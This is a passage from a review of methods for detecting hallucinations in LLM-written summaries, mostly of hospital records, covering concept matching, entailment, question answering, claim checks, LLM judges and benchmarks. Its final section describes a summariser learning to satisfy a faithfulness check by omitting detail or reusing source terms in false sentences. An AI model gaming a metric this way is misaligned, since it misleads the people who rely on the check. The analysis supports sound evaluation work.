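Doses need a separate check. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, tested how well LLMs list a patient's current medicines and scored the lists by exact string match, which counts "metformin 500mg" as wrong if the record has "Metformin 500 MG Oral Tablet". Converting both to the ingredient metformin would solve this, but a summary that wrongly gives the dose as 1,000 mg would then also match.

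Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, call exact matching of UMLS identifiers "far too strict". UMLS is so large that two names for the same thing can get different identifiers, and the program that assigns them makes mistakes with abbreviations. The team labelled 1,000 pairs of terms by hand as synonyms, related or unrelated, and used most of them to train a classifier that predicts whether two identifiers mean the same thing.

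Medical vocabularies treat ceftriaxone and Rocephin as synonyms, but ceftriaxone and "antibiotics" as only related. A concept check should accept the second pair only if the source says "ceftriaxone" and the summary says "antibiotics", the broader term. The check can use SNOMED CT to find which term is broader.

### Synonym groups

A later system by the same researchers doesn't use identifiers at all. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2024), in *SPEER*, wanted LLMs to write better summaries of hospital stays, and they needed to know which terms in a patient's notes meant the same. They form what they call entity synonym groups in four steps:

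1. A medical entity recogniser marks every problem, test and treatment in the notes.
2. SapBERT, an embedding model trained on medical synonyms, converts each mention into a vector.
3. The program links two mentions if they are identical or have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. The team chose this threshold because it agreed best with 1,000 pairs that they had labelled by hand.
4. Mentions that are linked directly or through other mentions form one group.

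An average hospital stay has 1,666 mentions, which this procedure reduces to 473 groups.

The last step can put different concepts in the same group. In the paper's example, "leukocytosis" links to "WBC count", which links to "white blood cell". Leukocytosis is an abnormally high white cell count, whereas a WBC count is a test whose result may be normal. If a check accepted any two members of a group as a match, it could miss a summary that reported leukocytosis in a patient whose count was normal. Tosun and colleagues found the same drift in meaning in chains of Turkish synonyms.

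The team used the matches to calculate two scores:

hallucination rate = summary mentions with no synonym in the source ÷ all mentions in the summary

source-guided recall = groups found in both the doctor's summary and the generated one ÷ groups found in the doctor's summary

The hallucination rate is 1 minus source precision, counted by mention. Source-guided recall includes only groups that also occur in the notes, so a model is not penalized for leaving out facts that the doctor knew from elsewhere.

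Adams and colleagues trained two small LLMs, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, on about 167,000 hospital stays. Each model received the notes alone, the notes with a list of important entities chosen by a separate classifier, or the notes with those entities marked. In the third method, SPEER, the model also lists the marked entities it will use in each sentence before writing it. The table gives averages over three test sets of about 1,000 stays each.

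| Method | Hallucination rate, Mistral | Recall, Mistral | Hallucination rate, Zephyr | Recall, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 12.6% | 33.9% | 13.8% | 38.6% |
| Notes and a list of entities | 15.1% | 40.1% | 13.2% | 41.5% |
| SPEER | 7.8% | 43.0% | 8.4% | 43.9% |

Adding a list made both models cover more of the important content, but Mistral also hallucinated more. The team suspects that the models relied on the list and made too little use of each term's context in the notes. SPEER improved coverage and reduced hallucination for both models.

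Some of the drop in the hallucination rate may come from how hallucinations are counted. SPEER encourages a model to reuse terms from the notes, and any term that occurs in the notes passes the check, even if the summary says something false about it. A separate faithfulness metric, which does not count matched entities, also improved, from 0.886 to 0.947 for Mistral and from 0.789 to 0.907 for Zephyr. SPEER therefore probably does reduce hallucination, though the size of the reduction is uncertain.

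Sentences without medical entities don't affect the hallucination rate. For example, doctors' summaries often end with a remark that the patient understood the instructions and will see their own doctor in two weeks. Adams and colleagues point out that the notes frequently don't support this. A model trained on such summaries learns to add the remark, and a check limited to problems, tests and treatments doesn't flag it.

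### A detector that uses no second LLM

Pator cites a medical fact-checker that reached an F1 of 0.856 for hallucination detection without using an LLM. The figure comes from Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*. An LLM writes the summaries, but ordinary rules and a medical entity recogniser do the extraction. They turn the summary and the patient's record into facts with four parts:

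(entity, attribute, value, time)

For example, a prescription might become (metoprolol, dosage, 50 mg daily, on discharge). The program links each entity to SNOMED CT, RxNorm or LOINC, then uses embeddings to find the most similar fact in the record. It uses similarity only to select the pair to compare, and bases the verdict on six rules.

| Rule | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Negation | The summary has "no evidence of pneumonia", but the record describes treatment for pneumonia |
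| Numbers | Creatinine is 1.2 mg/dL in the summary and 2.1 in the record |
| Time | The fever ends before discharge in the summary but persists until discharge in the record |
| Incompatible states | The patient is on a breathing tube and breathing unaided at the same time |
| Implication | The summary mentions pneumonia but leaves out the antibiotics |
| Presence | The summary leaves out an important treatment that the record contains |

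The last two rules look for omissions. The negation rule relies on words such as "no", "denies" and "ruled out", and could catch the false diagnosis of diabetes in the earlier example. The four parts of a fact do not include the person it describes, so the mother's breast cancer could still pass as the patient's unless the attribute happens to identify her.

Zeba and colleagues tested the program on 3,786 facts from 104 summaries. These counts follow from the rates they report:

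| | Program passes the fact | Program flags the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the record | 2,340 | 502 |
| Not supported | 288 | 656 |

The published F1 of 0.856 measures how well the program recognises supported facts. The program flagged 1,158 facts as unsupported, and 656 of those flags were correct, a precision of 57%. There were 944 unsupported facts in total, so its recall was 69.5%. Its F1 for detecting hallucinations is therefore 0.62. Because three quarters of the facts were supported, a program that marked every fact as supported would have scored 0.858 on the published measure, slightly above this program's 0.856.

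Even 0.62 may be too high for fully automatic use, because clinicians reviewed the extracted facts before the comparison. A result from the experiment meant to show each rule's value is also hard to accept. Removing the number rule reportedly lowered the share of supported facts that passed from 82% to 66%, but a fact must satisfy every rule to pass, so removing one should let more facts through.

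The design is still useful because each flag can include the rule that failed. A doctor who sees "numerical mismatch" next to a creatinine value knows what to look up.

### Which metrics agree with clinicians

In a 2023 study, Adams and colleagues asked six clinicians to check 29 generated summaries of hospital stays against 703 notes. The patients all had HIV and complicated medical histories. The researchers highlighted an average of 27 items per summary, including diagnoses, drugs and actions such as "discharged to home", and the clinicians classified each one.

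| Verdict | Share of items |
|---|---|
| No mistake | 82% |
| Incorrect details | 11% |
| Not in the notes | 4% |
| Missing details that make the item misleading | 3% |

Only about one error in five was an item absent from the notes, which is the type of error that comparing identifiers detects best. Incorrect details were nearly three times as common, and clinicians considered 57% of them critical, meaning they could harm the patient's treatment. One summary repeated, word for word, an earlier note's recommendation to rest, although the patient was gravely ill by discharge. The model that produced these summaries predates current LLMs, so the proportions may differ today.

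The team then compared automatic metrics with the share of faulty items in each of the 245 sentences.

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled metric | A small model's imitation of several other metrics combined | 0.564 |
| BARTScore | How probable the sentence is, given the source | 0.539 |
| CTC | How many words look fake to a model trained on altered summaries | 0.507 |
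| BERTScore | Similarity of token embeddings | 0.482 |
| Coverage | The share of words copied from the notes | 0.457 |
| Entailment | Whether the source implies the sentence | 0.453 |

None of these metrics compares medical identifiers. The closest is coverage, which counts copied words and did about as well as the entailment model. Coverage correlated at 0.391 with items absent from the notes, 0.249 with incorrect details, and 0.021 with missing details, on which all the metrics did poorly. CTC was best at finding items absent from the notes, and entailment was best at finding incorrect details.

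Coverage probably did so well because the model copied about 95% of its words from the source. Coverage's correlation fell steeply on sentences with more rewording. On the quarter of sentences that copied least, the correlation for BARTScore trained on news fell to 0.30, while two versions trained on medical text reached 0.42 and 0.43. Current LLMs reword heavily, so medical training is likely to matter more for their summaries than the overall correlations suggest.

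The amount of source text also made a large difference. Metrics that received only the one or two best-matching sentences averaged a correlation of 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.09 for those that received as much of the notes as they could process. Selecting every sentence that shared a UMLS concept with the summary gave 0.36, the lowest result of the six selection methods. A common diagnosis may appear in dozens of notes, so a shared identifier does little to show which note contains the evidence.

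### Removing facts to create hallucinations

Natural hallucinations are rare and take experts a long time to find. In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) created artificial ones by changing the source and leaving the summary alone. They used ACI-Bench, a public collection of doctor-patient conversations with matching notes. Claude Sonnet 3.5 picked several facts from each note, such as the patient's knee pain, and rewrote the conversation without them, so each removed fact became a hallucination in the note.

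Medical scribes checked all 570 rewritten conversations and corrected 428 lines, or 0.75 per conversation. For comparison, experts labeled natural errors in notes written by four LLMs. These errors included inferences and misunderstandings as well as hallucinations.

A good detector's score should change steadily as the number of errors increases. The table gives the absolute value of the correlation between the two.

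| Method | Removed facts | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| AlignScore, a general entailment-based metric | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| One prompt asking for the number of unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| One prompt asking for a list of unsupported facts | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Facts from both texts, matched by an LLM | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Facts from both texts, matched by medical embeddings | 0.42 | 0.37 |
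| Facts from the note, checked by an LLM against the whole conversation | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The fact-counting detectors split the text into small facts. For example, "Patient is a 35-year-old male with hypertension" becomes three facts: age, sex and diagnosis. In the most successful versions, an LLM extracts facts from both the conversation and the note. The program then counts the facts in the note that have no match in the conversation. It identifies matches either by prompting the LLM or by requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.75.

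General detectors were at a disadvantage because patients use everyday words while notes use medical terms, and because the conversations are much longer than the notes. Many general detectors also give the whole note one score, which can hide a single unsupported fact that a count of unsupported facts would include.

FENICE had the highest correlation on removed facts but almost none on natural errors. BN and colleagues suggest that it responds to the large changes in the rewritten conversations and misses subtler errors. A removed fact is also unusually easy to detect, because the conversation no longer mentions it. In a natural misunderstanding, the patient may have mentioned the drug or symptom in another context, so a detector has to identify how the note misrepresents it. A test built from removed facts therefore favours methods that look for content missing from the conversation, including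 concept checks.

The original notes may also have added noise to the test. Fox and colleagues audited 45 ACI-Bench notes and found discrepancies with the conversation in every one, with an average of 7.1 important ones per note. Some of these are omissions, which would not affect a hallucination count, but any that are hallucinations were already in the original notes, which the test counted as having none.

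The best correlation on natural errors, 0.37, accounts for only about 14% of the variation, so it is useful for comparing systems but gives little assurance about a single note. Comparing two lists of facts also worked better here than checking each fact against the conversation, although Agrawal's results with triples suggested the opposite. The team thinks a list reduces the amount of irrelevant text. On XSum news summaries, the embedding versions did better when searching the article (0.24) than when comparing lists (0.13 to 0.16). Extracting facts from the source therefore seems most useful when the source is a long, rambling conversation.

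### Finding what the summary leaves out

Omissions are often more common than hallucinations in medical notes. Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 12,999 sentences and measured a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, figures Pator also reports. An omitted fact has no sentence in the note, so the two percentages can't both be shares of the same sentences. They show roughly how common each problem is, but not the exact ratio between them.

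*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which clinicians also found more omissions (46) than hallucinations (five) across 147 AI-generated chart summaries. Pator's experiment used 200 simulated patients, five models and four ways of formatting the records. Precision was higher than recall in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and format and equal in the other five, so models more often left out a current medicine than listed a wrong one.

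Asking an LLM judge whether anything is missing doesn't work well. Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that differed by a single error and measured how reliably a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not make the judges usable on single notes.

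The team's explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. What helped was a reverse concept check, in which the model first lists the facts in the conversation and then looks for each one in the note. There were two versions:

| Version | Notes with an omission that it flags | Complete notes that it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
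| Listing and checking in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt also cost about a tenth as much when there was one note per consultation. But it still missed nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission. Both versions had particular trouble when the note still mentioned the omitted fact elsewhere, for example when it no longer recorded a finding under the examination but still cited it in the conclusions.

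For long records, a list of every fact missing from the summary has the usual problem that most of the omissions are harmless. In the SPEER data, only 5.7% of the synonym groups in a patient's notes also appeared in the doctor's summary.

OmitEHR learns which facts matter from summaries that doctors wrote. For 5,000 hospital stays, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label whether the doctor's summary reflected each sentence of the notes. They then trained a smaller model to predict these labels. For a new AI-written summary, this model ranks the sentences in the patient's notes, and an LLM checks whether the summary covers the top 100. Any of these sentences that the summary does not cover are treated as possible omissions.

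Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which method had found them. The comparison method used an LLM to judge the importance of every sentence.

| | OmitEHR | LLM judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one doctor | 141 of 250 (56%) | 83 of 250 (33%) |
| Candidates confirmed by both doctors | 71 of 250 (28%) | 17 of 250 (7%) |

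OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary, depending on the LLM that checked coverage, which was about one-sixth the cost of the alternative. The low agreement between the doctors shows how much the definition of an important omission depends on the reader. An LLM's short explanation of each candidate omission's context may also have influenced the doctors. The review included no decoys to measure how often they would confirm a harmless omission.

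Nobody knows how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the doctors did not read the full records to find them. It could be many, since the coverage check uses only the top 100 sentences from each stay. An average stay in the test data had about 595 sentences, and the labels marked about 219 of them as reflected in the doctor's summary. On average, the top 100 contained only 52% of a stay's marked sentences. Many of the other marked sentences may repeat the same facts, but an important fact that appears only in them would never reach the check.

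## How does it compare with other detectors, and what does it add to them?

The main alternatives to a concept check use a model to judge whole statements. They can detect when a summary reverses a finding or swaps two people, even if every name and number in it comes from the source. But they take more computing time, and some flag a statement without showing which word caused the problem.

| Method | What it compares | Main cost | What a flag points to | Errors it can catch that a concept check misses |
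|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept check | Concepts in the summary and the source | Extracting the concepts | A word or phrase | – |
| Entailment model | The summary, or one sentence of it, with a passage of the source | One run of a small model per pair of texts | A sentence or the whole summary | Reversed facts, swapped roles |
| Question-answering check | The answers that the two texts give to the same questions | Models that write and answer the questions | The phrase that the question asks for | Swapped roles |
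| Claim-by-claim verification | Each claim in the summary with the source | Splitting the summary, then checking every claim | A claim | Reversed facts, invented motives |
| LLM judge | The whole summary with the whole source | A large model reads the full source | Whatever the prompt asks for | All of these, and errors that span several sentences |

### Entailment models

In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran an entailment model on an ordinary laptop and tested it on 2,000 summaries. About half contained errors that ChatGPT had written to sound plausible. Faujdar and Kadvani measured AUC, the chance that a hallucinated summary gets a more suspicious score than a faithful one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

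| What the model read | AUC |
|---|---|
| First 800 characters of the source | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| The whole source in chunks, with one summary sentence at a time | 0.683 |

Half of the sources had more than 3,458 characters, so the first version left out about three quarters of a typical document. The score fell again at 3,200 characters, probably because many of these inputs were longer than the model's normal limit. The best version compares each summary sentence with every chunk, keeps the highest entailment score for each sentence and averages those scores.

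That version needs about twenty times as many runs. The laptop managed 3.9 runs per second, so one summary would take about five seconds. A simple word-overlap measure processed about 900 texts per second on the same machine, and a concept check that only compares strings should be closer to that speed.

The entailment score also covers a whole sentence, so a low score doesn't show which detail is wrong. If the Leeds summary gave 472 patients instead of 412, a low score would apply to the council, the date, the patients and the Saturday services together, whereas a concept check would flag "472 patients".

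### Question-answering checks

Like a concept check, a question-answering check begins by extracting names and noun phrases from the summary. For each phrase, one model writes a question that the phrase answers, and another model answers the question from the source. The program then compares that answer with the phrase.

A concept check passes the false summary in which the council ends the Saturday services, but this method catches the error. It extracts "the council" from the summary and generates the question "Who will end the Saturday services?" The answer in the source is "the clinic", which doesn't match.

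But the check generates no questions about phrases that the extractor misses, which is why *QAFactEval* did much worse when it extracted named entities instead of noun phrases. An invented motive is easier to catch if it contains a noun. The check generates no question from "reluctantly", but it can turn "hoping to embarrass the council" into "Whom did Osei hope to embarrass?", which the source does not answer.

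Question-answering detectors also have to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues (2025) add in *HalluTree* that separate questions may not test the reasoning behind a claim that combines several facts. In older tests by Fischer and colleagues, question answering agreed with human ratings about as weakly as the entity check did.

### Claim-by-claim verification

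Claim-by-claim methods split the summary into short statements and check each one. In *Factored Verification* (2023), an LLM does the splitting and another prompt estimates the probability that each claim is correct. The method multiplies these probabilities to score the summary:

P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

The summary score depends heavily on length, since twenty claims with a probability of 0.97 each give a score of only 0.54. The method can reject an invented motive even when the summary introduces no new name. In the paper's example, the source describes a transport policy and the summary adds that the policy's purpose was sustainability. A concept check would miss this if the source mentioned sustainability elsewhere.

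Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, use a small entailment model to check the claims, which costs less. Their method, HallDetect, has four steps:

1. An LLM splits the summary into claims and keeps the original wording.
2. A program divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, for a total of 31.
3. The entailment model compares each claim with every chunk. The claim's score is its highest probability of entailment minus its highest probability of contradiction.
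4. The program combines the scores *s* into a risk for the whole summary and flags it if the risk is above 0.5:

risk = 1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

If any claim scores zero or less, the risk is automatically 1. One clear contradiction is therefore enough to flag the summary.

An invented addition may have less effect. Suppose three supported claims in the Leeds summary score 0.9 each, while the state grant scores 0.05 because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The risk is 0.56, so HallDetect flags the summary. With nine supported claims, the risk falls to 0.33 and HallDetect no longer flags the summary. A concept check that extracts noun phrases would flag the grant in both cases.

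On a set of news summaries from QAGS, HallDetect had a recall of 0.96 to 1.00, depending on which of three LLMs split the summaries, compared with 0.52 for the same entailment model applied to whole articles. Its precision was lower, at 0.58 to 0.64 compared with 0.83, but its F1 was higher, at 0.73 to 0.77 compared with 0.64. The experiment split the summaries and chunked the articles at the same time, so it does not show which change helped more.

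HallDetect did much worse on summaries of dialogue, where its precision never exceeded 0.224, so more than three in four flags were false alarms. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare it with MiniCheck, a small model trained for the same task, and they call that comparison the most important one still to make.

### The newest benchmark results

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* tracks how well models detect whether a document supports a statement. In November 2026, its best published result was an average balanced accuracy of 79.45% across 11 datasets, from the model nimble-v4-max. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51% for a system they sell, which combines three models. Its lead of 0.06 points is much smaller than the margin of error, which is about one point either way.

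Systems with similar averages can make different mistakes. The table gives results for GauntletScore and its three component models on a sample of 2,992 claims. Readers A and B are fast commercial models that return probabilities instead of text, and Reader C is a leading general-purpose LLM.

| System | Supported claims that pass | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
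| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

These rates would still produce many false alarms in ordinary use. If 110 of 1,000 claims lacked support, as in the Google sample, Reader C would catch about 87 of them and wrongly flag about 181 supported claims, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. Reader A would catch about 75 and wrongly flag 93, so 44% of its flags would be correct. The benchmark contains many difficult cases, and real summaries may be easier, but false alarms are clearly a problem for other detectors as well as for concept checks.

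*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores on a cleaned version of the benchmark with one extra dataset. GPT-5.2 reached a macro F1 of 86.1, and the paper's own model, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 86.4. MiniCheck scored 80.7 and AlignScore, an older entailment-based model, 75.6. These figures use a different measure and different labels, so they do not show that GPT-5.2 beats the 2026 systems. The benchmark needed cleaning because an earlier review had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabelled.

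GPT-5.2 and the small model differ much more in cost than in accuracy. Checking 1,200 examples cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and about $0.10 with the small model. The small model also explains each verdict, although the explanation may not identify the wrong word.

Si and colleagues tested ten detectors and found that splitting statements into smaller facts hardly changed their results, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.5. Splitting probably helps more with longer summaries. On multi-sentence news summaries, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries and Reader A caught 21. In eight of the 15 cases that only GauntletScore got right, reading one sentence at a time had isolated the detail that was wrong.

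Neither paper tests a concept check on its own, so these benchmarks do not establish how far it trails the newest models.

### How LLM judges err

An LLM judge can point to individual words if prompted to. *RAGTruth* (2024) prompts its judge to list the spans in a summary that conflict with the article or have no basis in it. This list gives an editor much the same output as a concept check, but it depends on how the model interprets both texts.

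LLM judges are often wrong about individual sentences. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared the verdicts of several LLM judges with one person's labels for 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, disagreed on up to 29%. If a judge is wrong on 10% of sentences and its errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of at least one wrong verdict in a ten-sentence summary.

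Newer judges may also be stricter. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a cited paper's abstract supports a scientific claim. GPT-5.4 labelled only 62% of the supported claims as supported and another 33% as having not enough information. The older GPT-4 labelled 81% as supported. The task differs from summarisation, but a judge this strict would flag many faithful sentences.

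In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge...*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared six LLM judges with radiologists. The judges assessed 180 summaries of the Russian-language records of 30 patients. Agreement on whether a summary contained hallucinations ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Those figures show less agreement than they seem to, because unrelated ratings score about 0.5 on average when W compares two sets of ratings, as it appears to here. Yes/no ratings produce many ties, which can lower W, so the exact level of agreement is hard to judge, but it may be no better than chance. The judges were mid-sized models compressed to run on two consumer graphics cards, and larger ones might do better. Borisov and colleagues advise against using such judges to look for hallucinations in medical text.

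Their examples suggest that a concept check would make different mistakes. The last column is a prediction, since the study did not run one.

| Patient's record | Summary | LLM judge | Concept check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy smoker, with no mention of alcohol abuse | "He abuses alcohol" | Missed the addition | Should flag it |
| Chest X-ray from 4 April 2025 | The same X-ray and date | Wrongly reported that the X-ray was not in the record | Should match the date |
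| Abdominal pain and nausea, with Covid-19 the year before | Admitted with cough and fever | Correctly flagged the symptoms | May miss them if the notes on Covid-19 mention both |
| Squamous cell carcinoma of the lung | Non-small-cell lung cancer | Flagged it, though the first is a type of the second | Would flag it too, unless a medical vocabulary links the terms |

The first two cases are the best argument for running a concept check alongside a judge. Ordinary code can reliably check whether a date occurs in a document, and the result does not depend on the wording of a prompt. The judge is still needed for cases like the third.

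### Designs that combine methods

*HalluTree* separates claims that a program can look up from claims that need reasoning. GPT-4o first splits the summary into claims, replaces pronouns with names, and sorts the claims into three groups:

- **Extractive** claims have direct support or a direct contradiction in the source. Two small detectors check each one, and the claim fails only if both reject it.
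- **Inferential** claims need several facts. An LLM gathers the facts, writes out numbered steps from them to the claim, and checks each step.
- **Unverifiable** claims are opinions or general knowledge unrelated to the source's subject. The program leaves them out.

The summary passes only if all its extractive and inferential claims pass. One example claim is that SriLankan Airlines operates only Airbus aircraft, apart from a discontinued air-taxi service. The written steps show the reader that this claim fails because the source does not give the make of the current fleet, although it does confirm that the air-taxi service ended.

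On five datasets from LLM-AggreFact, *HalluTree* averaged 74.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 72.6% for GPT-4o and 76.1% for Bespoke-MiniCheck, a specialised 7-billion-parameter model. Its average fell to 67.2% when every claim was treated as extractive, and to 72.6% when every claim was treated as inferential. It did best on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims of which 58% were inferential. Its 83.7% there was the highest score in the 2025 comparison, but nimble-v4-max had reached 87.1% by November 2026.

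Every stage requires LLM calls, and a claim in the wrong group gets the wrong test. Leaving out general knowledge also means that a false definition added to a summary might never be checked. A concept check could catch some of these errors by flagging names and terms that the source lacks. It could also check the simplest extractive claims, such as dates and amounts, before the program uses a model.

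*From Tokens to Semantics* shows why any such detector needs the source document. The study tested methods that generate ten answers to the same prompt and treat disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination. For 99% of the hallucinated financial summaries, all the answers had the same meaning. The standard version of the method had an AUC of 0.492 on GPT-5.4, which is no better than guessing.

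GauntletScore provides a rare measurement of what a simple concept check adds to strong models. After the models judge a claim, a rule compares the claim's numbers with those in the source and can reject the claim. The rule decided 136 of the 29,320 test claims, rejecting 29 that were unsupported and 107 that were supported, so only 21% of its rejections were correct.

The benchmark contains many more supported claims than unsupported ones, but balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight. The rule wrongly rejected 0.47% of the supported claims and caught another 0.45% of the unsupported ones, so its effects roughly cancelled out. It probably caught so few because the models had already caught most of the wrong numbers. A number check does not seem worthwhile as a final veto over good models, but it may be more useful for flagging claims for a second look.

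### A first filter

A concept check can run before a more compute-intensive checker and send it only the flagged words, with their sentence and the most relevant source passages. In the hand-labelled sample by Akani and colleagues, 42 of the 145 entities that exact matching flagged were hallucinations. If a second checker correctly recognised 80% of the hallucinations and 80% of the faithful entities, it would confirm about 34 hallucinations and leave about 21 false alarms. This would raise the share of correct flags from 29% to 62%, but it would also dismiss about eight real hallucinations.

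LLM judges tend to accept outside knowledge as support for a summary. A second checker for summaries of patients' records should therefore confirm a flag unless it can quote a passage in the record that supports the summary's wording.

Other systems divide the work in a similar way. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a design in which a small model quickly flags text and an LLM explains the flagged cases. In GauntletScore, two fast models assess every claim, and a slower third model is used unless both are confident that the source supports the claim. The developers had tuned the system for accuracy, so it used the slower model for 80% of the claims. The fast models settled the other 20% on their own, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct.

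A concept check can't safely clear text as those two models do, because a sentence can be false even if all its concepts match. A filter that sends only flagged words to the second, stronger checker will never catch the errors that the concept check misses. For a patient's record or a contract, it makes more sense to run the stronger checker on every sentence and use the flags to focus it. For less important documents, a person could review a random sample of the unflagged sentences to estimate how many errors get through.

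### Choosing among candidate summaries

A concept check can also help prevent hallucinations. An LLM can write several summaries of the same document, and a program can choose the one with the fewest unmatched concepts. Akani and colleagues tested this with BART in 2023. For each CNN/DailyMail article, they generated 77 summaries by varying how the model picked its next word. The program, which used rules to recognise variant names, kept the summaries with the lowest share of unmatched entities, then chose the one BART gave the highest probability.

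The table shows the results of the same experiment on XSum. Beam search, the standard method, follows several likely word sequences and returns the best one. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a journalist's summary, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How the program chose the summary | Summaries with an out-of-source entity | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 52.48% | 45.32 |
| Most probable candidate | 61.24% | 40.26 |
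| Candidate with the best entailment score | 54.98% | 40.92 |
| Fewest unmatched entities, then most probable | 21.49% | 40.16 |

Selecting summaries by unmatched entities cut the share with an out-of-source entity by more than half. The program picks a candidate without unmatched entities whenever there is one, so in the remaining 21.49% of cases every candidate must have contained at least one. Generating more candidates might help, but not if the model keeps adding the same kind of detail to all of them.

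Almost all of the drop in ROUGE-1 from 45.32 to 40.16 came from replacing beam search with a varied set of candidates, since the most probable candidate in that set scored 40.26. The check itself lowered the score by only 0.1 points. XSum's reference summaries also contain many unsupported names, and leaving those out lowers ROUGE even when it makes the summary more faithful.

Choosing summaries by entailment score barely reduced the number of unmatched names. Entailment scoring and concept matching evidently catch different errors, so it makes sense to use both. A program could first discard candidate summaries with unmatched concepts, then choose the one whose claims are best supported by the source.

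The evidence that selection made the summaries more faithful is thin. Two annotators judged whether the entities in summaries of ten XSum articles were used in the right context. At first, one annotator found that the share of correctly used entities rose from 49% with beam search to 60% with selection, but the other gave both methods 61%. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.38), partly because many of the articles were about sport and required outside knowledge. After they discussed and settled their disagreements, the share was 48.67% with beam search and 61.67% with selection.

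### When the summariser learns to satisfy the check

Selection lowers the number of unmatched entities by design, so the fall from 52.48% to 21.49% doesn't measure how much hallucination fell. A growing share of the remaining errors are ones the check can't detect. Across the whole XSum test, an average of 6.92% of the entities in a selected summary were unmatched, but the annotators found that about 38% of the entities in their ten selected summaries were used wrongly. If those ten are typical, most of the wrongly used entities had a match in the article, but the summary made a false statement about them.

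A summariser can also improve its score by leaving out detail. "A local service is changing" contains almost nothing for the extractor to test. Copying whole sentences from the source also gives perfect source precision, but this defeats the purpose of an abstractive summary. The BART model that Nan and colleagues retrained removed an error by no longer naming countries, but a program that only rewards fewer unmatched names would not penalise a summary for dropping a correct and important name.

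Training probably creates stronger pressure than selection, because it changes what the model writes rather than only choosing among summaries it already writes. If training rewards source precision, the model may learn to reuse the source's vocabulary whether or not the resulting sentences are true. It may also stop drawing reasonable inferences, because the check penalises their new words just as it penalises fabrications.

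An LLM judge or an entailment model would have the same problem if used as a training target, though the summariser would exploit different weaknesses. A fair test therefore needs a detector that was not used for selection or training, and a measure of how much important content the summaries still cover. Adams and colleagues used both when they evaluated SPEER. The detector should also be of a different kind, because a second entity recogniser would still miss a false sentence whose names all match the source, while a claim-level checker or a human reader might catch it.
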